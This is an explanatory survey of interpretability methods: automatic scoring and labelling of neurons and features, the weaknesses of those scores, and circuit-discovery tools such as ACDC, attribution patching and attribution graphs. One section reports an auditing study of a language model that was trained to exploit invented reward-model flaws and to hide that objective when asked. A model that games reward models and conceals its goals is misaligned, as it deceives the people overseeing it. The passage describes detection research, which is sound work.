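The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The researchers estimate that the same work with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet had the highest score. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, which is a more discouraging result than that of the nine-model study. Much of the difference between models came from a minority of units that were almost impossible to read. When the researchers followed one model through training, its score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complicated ones.

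The program measures how readable a unit is far faster than tests with people can, but it does not explain what the unit does. Its close match with people's results also suggests that the forced-choice task depends mostly on visual resemblance. The program probably shares the weakness that Colin and colleagues found, since it too can score highly by recognising which answer is wrong.

### Blinded ratings of neurons and features

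Text does not allow the same quick visual comparison, so researchers have often relied on ratings instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of the researchers rated neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were which. He saw examples from across the range of activations, so he did not judge components only by their strongest cases.

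The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median feature scored 12, meaning he formed a confident, specific hypothesis that consistently fitted the examples. Blinding the rater mattered because his team had built the autoencoder and hoped it would work. But he was the only rater, and his scores measure whether he found a convincing explanation, not whether it was correct.

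The advantage may not extend to images. In an exploratory analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues used their machine score to compare a vision model's original units with features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. However, the score uses extreme examples, where the original units already look fairly clear, so it could miss an improvement at weaker activations.

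### Searching for a planted objective

These experiments all measured how well people recognise or describe a component, and their response times were for single answers. A direct test of speed would randomly assign people to work with or without a tool and measure how long each group takes to reach a correct explanation. None of the experiments above did this. An auditing exercise at Anthropic was closer to real research, because the teams had a deadline and the organisers knew the right answer.

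In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They taught it about a set of invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to take advantage of some of them. The model also learned not to reveal this objective when asked. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

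Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the time limit. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out the objective.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill and luck. It is even weaker evidence about the value of interpretability tools, since the successful teams could also search the training data, where a document can reveal an objective without anyone looking inside the network. Unlike an auditor of an ordinary model, the teams also knew that there was something to find and had an organiser to confirm when the search was over. The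 teams did not need to explain how the model's components produced the behaviour, as Wang and colleagues had tried to do for the indirect object, so they could identify the objective correctly and still leave almost every neuron and attention head unexplained.

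## Labelling neurons and features automatically at scale

Nick Cammarata, who had studied the curve detectors by hand, later suggested having GPT-4 explain neurons, and his colleagues at OpenAI turned the idea into a procedure that could cover a whole language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger, 1.5-billion-weight relative of GPT-2 small. One model writes an explanation of a neuron, a second uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. Most automatic labelling since then has followed the same steps but made each one cheaper.

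### Explain, simulate, score

Researchers first run the model being studied on a large collection of texts and record each neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes how GPT-4 then labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts that activated it most, out of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. The prompt listed each token with its activation, rescaled from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to, such as "names of cities".

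Next, another copy of GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It receives the explanation and some text, but not the real activations, and estimates how active the neuron would be at each token. It assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 6 a probability of 75% and 10 a probability of 25%, the simulated activation is 7.

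The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s, taken over all tokens in all the excerpts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that predicted half of every activation would still score 1.

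Suppose a neuron responds only to "Paris", and GPT-4 has explained it as "names of cities". On a sentence of six tokens, the activations might look like this:

| | She | flew | from | Paris | to | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated (s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The real activations average 1.5 and the simulated ones average 3. Each of the four tokens with two zeros adds (−1.5) × (−3) = 4.5 to the top of the formula, "Paris" adds 7.5 × 6 = 45, and "Rome" subtracts 9, for a total of 54. The squared differences add up to 67.5 for the real activations and 108 for the simulated ones. The score is therefore 54 / √(67.5 × 108), or 0.63. The explanation "Paris" would have scored 1. But if the sentence had ended before "Rome", both explanations would have scored 1, and the score would not have shown that one was too broad.

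The choice of text matters a great deal because many neurons are rarely active, and a random sample may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore mixed random excerpts with ones that strongly activated the neuron, a method they called top-and-random scoring.

They also tried a test that involves the subject model's output. In ablation scoring, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, the researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and see how much its predictions of the next token change:

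ablation score = 1 − E[D(simulated, real)] / E[D(average, real)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones, and E is the average over texts. In the second D, the researchers hold the neuron at its average activation. An explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average activation. This score takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found that plain correlation was a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations. Otherwise, one copy of GPT-4 might have written explanations that let the other predict the activations but meant nothing to a human reader.

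### Results on GPT-2 XL

GPT-4's explanations scored above 0.7 for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. The score is a correlation, so an explanation that scores 0.7 accounts for about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the variance in a neuron's activation across the top-and-random excerpts. The score does not measure how much of the neuron's effect on the model the explanation captures, or how well the explanation would do on ordinary text. The 1.7% figure also reflects GPT-4's performance in 2023, and researchers re-examined GPT-2 XL with AI agents in 2026.

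*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of about 0.15 over all neurons, with lower scores in later layers. When OpenAI announced the study, it reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 but described most of them as not very interesting. GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that the researchers found interesting.

Explanations written by OpenAI's human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's but still poorly, so GPT-4's ability was only part of the problem. A polysemantic neuron may have no description that is both short and accurate. The simulator also predicted activations less accurately than people did from the same explanations, so a good explanation could get a low score.

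Explanations improved slowly with larger explainer models, but scores dropped sharply when the researchers tried larger subject models. A method for checking large models would need scores that rise with the size of the subject model.

Bills and colleagues raised the scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded. Later agents repeat this loop many times. They also looked for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and then adjusted the direction to match the activations simulated from that explanation. After repeated rounds in layer 10, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. However, they had selected these directions for being easy to explain, which does not show that GPT-2 XL uses them. Sparse autoencoders find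 directions without relying on explanations, and most later work on automatic labelling has used their features.

### Cheaper scores

Sparse autoencoders made the computation needed for scoring a more serious problem, since a single autoencoder can have millions of features. Simulation requires an estimate for every token of every excerpt. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced simulation with simple judgements. The paper's code became Delphi, a free library from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

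In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a shuffled set of short texts, and judges which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the program marks some tokens in each text, and the model judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. One example in the fuzzing prompt uses a feature for positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The right answer is yes for a text with "tight end" marked, and no for a sentence about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked. Both texts are about football, so a model that judged only by subject would get the second one wrong.

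Researchers usually report the result as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

A model that answered yes every time would score 50%, even if most of the texts activated the feature.

EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 (about 0.09 cents per feature) using Llama 3.1, an open model, or $8,500 (0.57 cents) using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000 (13 cents). EleutherAI considered Llama's explanations reasonably good, though somewhat worse than Claude's. It also found that explanations written by language models were similar to those written by people.

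The saving comes with a loss of detail, because a yes or no answer does not show whether an explanation can separate strong activations from weak ones. Simulation is at least meant to measure this.

### A small explainer trained for one job

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, made the explainer itself cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to write neuron descriptions from text that strongly activates each neuron, which means they continued its training on examples of that single task. They then used it to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each.

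Their explainer did better than GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The explainer's descriptions averaged 0.61 on an automatic score, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. Choi and colleagues describe the quality as similar to an expert's, which is fair given the small difference. Comparing these scores with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL would be unfair, because the subject model, the test texts and the simulator were all different. An automatic score may also put human writers at a disadvantage, since they naturally write for people rather than a simulator.

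Even so, the result made explanations cheaper to write. In 2023 OpenAI needed its most capable model to write them, and they were worse than people's. A year later, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor wrote explanations that scored at least as well as people's on the automatic measure.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to describe its own internal features did so better than other models, including more capable ones. If that holds generally, the best explainer for a new model might be a fine-tuned copy of it, so each release would need a newly trained explainer.

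### Explanations that miss or overreach

An explanation can score highly on selected excerpts without being true of the neuron in general. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a selection that favoured the method. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that mention the concept it describes, and on no others.

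An explanation can fail this test in two ways. If it is too broad, like "names of cities" for a neuron that responds to "Paris", the neuron will stay silent on many texts that match. Precision is the share of matching texts on which the neuron does activate, and it came to 0.64. If the explanation is too narrow, or misses a second meaning, the neuron will activate on texts that don't match. Recall is the share of activating texts that the explanation covers, and this was only 0.50. The usual combination of the two is

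F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.56. Explanations near the top of the ranking were therefore wrong about a large share of the texts.

An explanation can be true but too broad. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4 Turbo labelled neuron 1774 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small "numbers and their related units". One user had written "Two digit numbers often as percents", and another mentioned percentages in parentheses. If the users are right, GPT-4 Turbo's label also covers distances, weights and prices that may not activate the neuron. The site gives no score for any of the three labels, so a visitor has to test them to find out whether the users are right.

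The way researchers choose examples encourages this error. The explainer usually receives the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and the test often uses more of the same. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that checking an explanation against these examples measures only recall. It does not show whether the neuron stays inactive on other texts that fit the explanation, or whether weaker activations have a different cause. People who took the photograph tests had the same difficulty with less extreme examples.

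Human raters are an expensive and imperfect remedy. In the later version of that work, raters recruited online cost about $2.20 for each neuron-explanation pair. Oikarinen (2026) also warns that these raters are not experts, so they may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require specialist knowledge.

Another fix, which takes less compute, is to sample from the whole range of activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline that sorts documents into bands, from those that don't activate a feature to those that activate it most. A small Gemini model writes a description of at most 20 words from 10 documents. The same model then guesses the band of each of 50 documents. The score is the correlation between the guessed and true order, so a description that fitted only the strongest examples would score badly.

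Another repair is to write new text from the explanation and see whether the component responds. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method of this kind by Singh, Hsu and colleagues. A language model writes passages that fit the explanation, and the researchers measure how far these raise the activation above its level on unrelated text:

score = (average on matching text − average on other text) / standard deviation

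This tests precision directly, because an explanation that is too broad will produce many passages that don't activate the component. Singh and colleagues checked whether the method could find a correct answer by building artificial components that responded to a known description, such as texts about mathematics. They recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the texts they could search. Real neurons are harder to explain because they were not built to match a phrase.

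Some neurons need more than one explanation. *NeuronScope* attributes much of the vagueness in neuron labels to the custom of giving each neuron a single description. It splits the description into clusters, which should improve precision but gives the reader more to check.

Huang and colleagues doubt that explanations should be written in ordinary language. Phrases such as "related to" are vague, so two readers can disagree about whether a text fits an explanation. A restricted form of English would be less ambiguous, but readers would need training to use it, and if they need training anyway, a programming language might work better. Few later projects have followed this advice, presumably because people want labels they can read at a glance.

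### What a component does to the output

Researchers can know exactly what activates a component without knowing its purpose. OpenAI's announcement gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalise the next word or help it count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the GPT-2 XL explanations. If a neuron represents a concept, changing its activation should change the outputs that depend on that concept. They intervened on the neurons and found little or no such effect, even for the most confident explanations. The explanations could still be right about which inputs activate the neurons, since many neurons may represent a concept together, so that changing one makes little difference. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether single neurons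 are the right units to explain.

Researchers have since developed methods that need little compute to describe a feature by its effects. One method takes a single matrix multiplication, between the feature's direction and the weights that turn the model's final list of numbers into a score for each possible next token. The tokens with the highest results are those that the feature promotes most directly. Another method strengthens the feature on a few inputs and records which tokens become more likely. Descriptions based on outputs predict a feature's effects better than descriptions based on the text that activates it, and combining the two works best overall.

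Some projects now use both. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the prompt for sorting features into types includes the tokens each feature promotes as well as the texts that activate it. But the project still scored interpretability by detection, with GPT-4o-mini picking out five activating texts from a set of ten, so a description could be wrong about a feature's effects without lowering its score.

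### The random-network control

A high score does not show that researchers have found something the subject model learned. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and labelled the resulting features in the usual way. The scores were often surprisingly close to those for trained models. Chen (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of automatic scores in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

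The labels for the random networks could have been correct. A network with random weights still turns each token into its own list of numbers, and text is full of regular patterns, so a sparse autoencoder could find a feature that responds only to the word "because". The label for that feature would be accurate and easy to verify, and its high score would be justified. But the label would describe a pattern in the text that any network would pass along, even one that cannot predict words.

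The result does not show that features from trained models are meaningless either. A feature for one word and a feature for an abstract idea can both score 0.9, so two sets of features can have similar average scores but represent very different things. OpenAI similarly found that most of the best-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL were dull. Researchers who want to claim they have found learned concepts need further evidence, such as a comparison with the random network or an experiment on the model's output.

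### Scores that depend on the test

Chen investigated a more basic problem, that some tests can be passed without reading the explanation. He examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. The activating examples were usually 17 tokens long, and the program had cut the text around the strongest activation, so it fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked achieved a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations.

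Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The exact figure depends on whether he found the right version. A second rule that used only the number of marks scored 96.9% without relying on their positions in the non-activating examples. Chen found related flaws in the current version of Delphi, which always marks the same position in texts that don't activate the feature. Delphi also showed the explainer 10 of the 50 examples it later used for testing.

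These rules show that the tests are flawed, but not that the language models cheated. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen could not determine whether the models used the number of marks.

Chen then built a fairer test, in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere in a longer passage. He used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, to simulate the activations of 49 features. The correlation between simulated and real activations was 0.331, and it fell to 0.013 when he gave Jev explanations of other features. An open model with 8 billion weights scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with the wrong ones. The explanations therefore carried information, though much less than a perfect score would require. Jev had scored 0.478 on the original excerpts, which were also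 shorter and had a different share of activating examples.

Swapping explanations is a simple control that any project could add. Chen also recommends that researchers cut texts at random points, mark activating and non-activating texts in the same way, and publish the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then repeated the process with one thing changed. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

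reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means the same features score well every time. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores are no more consistent than chance. The table gives the value for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

| What they changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
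|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely changed when the team reworded an explanation, as they should. But the features' ranking changed almost completely when the team drew a different random set of examples from the same texts. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

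Some of the variation between collections of texts is expected, because a feature for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain the large changes between two general collections of web text, or between two samples from the same one. Averaging hid these changes; on Pythia-160M, for example, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections. A researcher comparing two whole models might therefore get a steady number, but one who picked the ten best-labelled features for closer study would be choosing partly by luck.

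The type of sparse autoencoder mattered much less than these choices. Published comparisons between autoencoders may therefore partly reflect how each team set up its test. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring under changed conditions before drawing conclusions, which multiplies the work in a step that people had tried hard to make efficient.

### Cost and quality in 2026

Labels are now cheap, and their price depends mainly on how carefully someone checks them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) compares two ways of labelling the same 26 features with GPT-4o-mini. An agent that tests and revises its explanation over four rounds uses 13 calls to the model and about 17,000 tokens per feature, which costs 0.6 cents. A single attempt with no testing costs one thirty-fourth as much. With the most expensive models, the agent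 would cost up to 13 cents per feature.

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which uses newer models, writing and evaluating each explanation costs about 2.35 cents in total. GPT-5.2 writes the explanation from 40 examples, using around 4,200 tokens, and the smaller GPT-5 mini evaluates it, using more than 26,000.

| Work | Models and method | Cents per component |
|---|---|---|
| *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, 2023 | GPT-4 explains, GPT-3.5 simulates | 5.6 |
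| EleutherAI, 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 0.09 |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Fine-tuned explainer with 8 billion weights | 4.6 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, one attempt, no testing | 0.02 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, four rounds of testing | 0.6 |
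| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, 2026 | GPT-5.2 explains, GPT-5 mini evaluates | 2.35 |

Prices have not fallen steadily, because researchers have spent some of the savings on better models and more testing. The 2023 figure assumes that each of the five prompts in that study cost the same. For 1.5 million features, the cheapest method in the table would cost about $270 and the last one about $35,000.

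Teams can also avoid paying for each call by running an open model themselves. Chen's open simulator processed 11,590 excerpts in two hours and ten minutes on one graphics processor. At about ten excerpts per component, that is roughly nine components scored per minute.

Quality has improved less clearly than cost. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, a recent Gemini model both wrote and scored the explanations, and average detection scores were about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, far above the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. But the Pythia scores were for features of a sparse autoencoder in a much smaller model, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the better explainer.

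When Chen had Jev, a newer simulator, simulate 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from GPT-4's 2023 explanations, the average score rose only from 0.160 to 0.197. Most of the gain came from better judging which excerpts activated a neuron overall. Jev was only slightly better at finding the tokens within an excerpt that activated it. This suggests that the scores had been low more because the explanations were weak, or the neurons had no short explanation, than because the simulator was weak.

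Labelling every feature can be wasteful, even at two cents each. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reports that a single prompt activates features about 4,200 times in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,200 times in Gemma-2-2B. If each activation were of a different feature, labelling and evaluating them all would cost about $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma. The paper's tool first estimates which features affect the model's answer, then labels at most 100 of them, which costs no more than $2.35 per prompt.

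## Tools that search for circuits

Labelling only the features that affect an answer takes few resources, but a list of labels does not show how the model reaches the answer. Explaining that requires the circuit, which includes the connections between the parts. The Redwood team found the indirect-object circuit by patching one group of paths after another and deciding each time where to look next. Several tools now automate much of this search.

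### ACDC: testing one connection at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) compared several circuits that researchers had found by hand and found that each project followed the same steps. The researchers chose a task, a set of prompts and a measure of performance. They decided how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons. Then they patched repeatedly to remove every part and connection not needed for the task. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching.

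ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's parts, such as attention heads and whole layers of neurons, and an edge joins two nodes when one can receive the other's output. In a transformer, a part can receive output from every earlier layer, so even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail the team used.

The user supplies the task prompts, a matching set of comparison prompts in which the task is absent, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

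1. Start with the full graph G as the candidate circuit H.
2. Go to the model's output and take one of the edges leading into it.
3. Replace what that edge carries with its value on the comparison prompt, and run the model.
4. Delete the edge permanently if the predictions barely change. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the other edges into that node, then move back through the model one node at a time.

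The rule in step 4 is to delete an edge e if

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. Suppose D is 0.10 and the threshold τ is 0.05. ACDC deletes an edge if removing it raises D to 0.12, but keeps the edge if removing it raises D to 0.30. Each test starts from the circuit left by earlier deletions, so many small losses can add up. The order of the tests can also matter, as the team found on one task.

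Researchers tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. In one task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it.

ACDC's results on the indirect-object task were less complete. When the team measured performance by logit difference, ACDC missed the negative name movers. These heads lower the correct name's score, so a circuit without them looks better by that measure. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also keep more edges.

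The settings mattered even more on two tiny transformers built to carry out known programs. ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from comparison inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero. A researcher studying an unknown mechanism would have no known circuit to compare against, and so could not tell which setting to trust. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard, since they probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

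### Attribution patching: estimating every connection at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces the separate tests with an estimate based on gradients:

L(patched) − L(original) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

L is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference. The edge carries e on the original prompt and e′ on the comparison prompt, and the gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes for small changes in e. If an edge carries 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, so patching that edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.

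One run on each prompt records e and e′ for every edge. A single backward pass, which developers also use to adjust weights in training, then gives all the gradients. The table shows the number of runs for 32,000 edges.

| Method | One pair of prompts | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every edge separately | 32,002 | 3,200,200 |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 300 |

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to score every edge and kept those with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative. They compared the method with ACDC on three tasks with published circuits. Attribution patching recovered the circuit best on two, and ACDC did better on the third.

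This is surprising because the individual estimates were poor. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. When Syed and colleagues changed one edge gradually from e to e′, its effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start overestimated the total effect.

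Rough estimates may still be good enough to separate a few important edges from thousands of irrelevant ones. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the published circuit had scores above 0.25 or below −0.25. Someone who needs to know how much one particular edge matters should patch it and measure the effect.

Attribution patching fails if L is the KL divergence from the original model. Before any patching, that divergence is at its minimum, zero, so every gradient is also zero and every edge appears irrelevant. The user needs a different measure, such as the logit difference, which requires knowing which answers to compare.

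Missed components are a more serious problem than false alarms. A researcher can check a false alarm with one patching run, but has no reason to check a component whose estimated effect is near zero. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways that attribution patching misses important components. They changed the method to reduce both, and added a way to put an upper limit on the probability that it still misses any. Even without these changes, attribution patching did better than the other fast methods they tried.

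The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes another improvement, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between e and e′. This approximates a curved effect more accurately but needs more runs. Syed and colleagues combined the fast and slow methods by using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This worked better than attribution patching alone on the Python task.

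### Attribution graphs: circuits made of features

ACDC and attribution patching can work with parts of any size, but most early studies used whole attention heads and layers of neurons. Since one head can have several unrelated roles, knowing that it belongs to a circuit may explain little. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built circuits from features instead.

The team at Anthropic first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, only a few of which are active at a time, but it learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons rather than its own input. Each feature takes its input from the model's activations at one layer and can help reproduce the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. The team then replaced the neurons with the transcoder to create a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest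 transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

Because a 50% match is not close enough, the team adjusts the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add correction terms, called error nodes, for everything the transcoder gets wrong, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches the original exactly, although the replacement may still reach it in a different way. The influence of one feature on another also becomes a simple product:

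edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

If a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 3 and its weight to a feature that promotes the letter D is 0.5, the edge between them is 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of all the edges into it.

The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the test model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

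An unedited graph is far too large to read. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A program therefore estimates each node's influence on the output along all possible paths and removes the weakest nodes. For another acronym, stricter pruning had these effects:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
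| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or removed features. The default pruning setting makes the graph readable but leaves out much of what the model did. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

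### Reading a graph

A person then has to name the features and group them. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three as one. They might need to keep them separate for a different question. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic grouping methods, but none produced all the groups they needed. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

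People also mislabelled features. When the team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, they labelled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when the feature was active. But nobody can list every relevant input for a feature involved in refusing harmful requests.

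The last step is to test the explanation on the original model. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. These results supported the idea of separate paths but did not confirm every detail. Across many pairs of features, the graphs' predicted influence had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

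Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding these circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. This is the developers' rough estimate, and it excludes the time to train the transcoder. It also covers only one prompt, whereas the Redwood team explained a whole task, so comparing it with the time per circuit by hand would exaggerate the saving. Two months after the research appeared, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates graphs for popular open models, and a Neuronpedia page for exploring them. This saves other researchers from writing the software, but they still have to read the graphs.

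For some behaviours, the attribution graph leaves out the important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph does not show why the model attended to that name. The indirect-object circuit largely explains why certain heads attend to "Mary" and not "John", so an attribution graph would miss most of it. When the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace the refusal to its cause.

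### A replication on a known mechanism

The interpretability company Goodfire tested attribution graphs on a task that researchers could already partly explain. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers and varied the start year across about 100 versions of the prompt to see what these features did.

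Many of the features were clearly relevant. Several became active just before a larger number in a sequence, and one of these even responded to a date in Roman numerals. The team also unexpectedly found features for odd and even numbers.

But the features behaved differently from the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had found. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years above about 60 whatever the start year, so it would support "62" even when the start year was 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for start years from 1706 to 1714. The transcoder may have divided one general mechanism into many narrow features, or it may have learned a different way to produce the same output. Choosing features from a single prompt, with the start year 1711, would also favour ones that suit that year.

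Goodfire takes the result as evidence that the method can find interesting structure "semi-autonomously". That seems fair, but the researchers chose the clearest features by hand, and they knew what mechanism to look for. Someone studying a new task would find it harder to tell which features reflect the model and which reflect the transcoder.

### Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons

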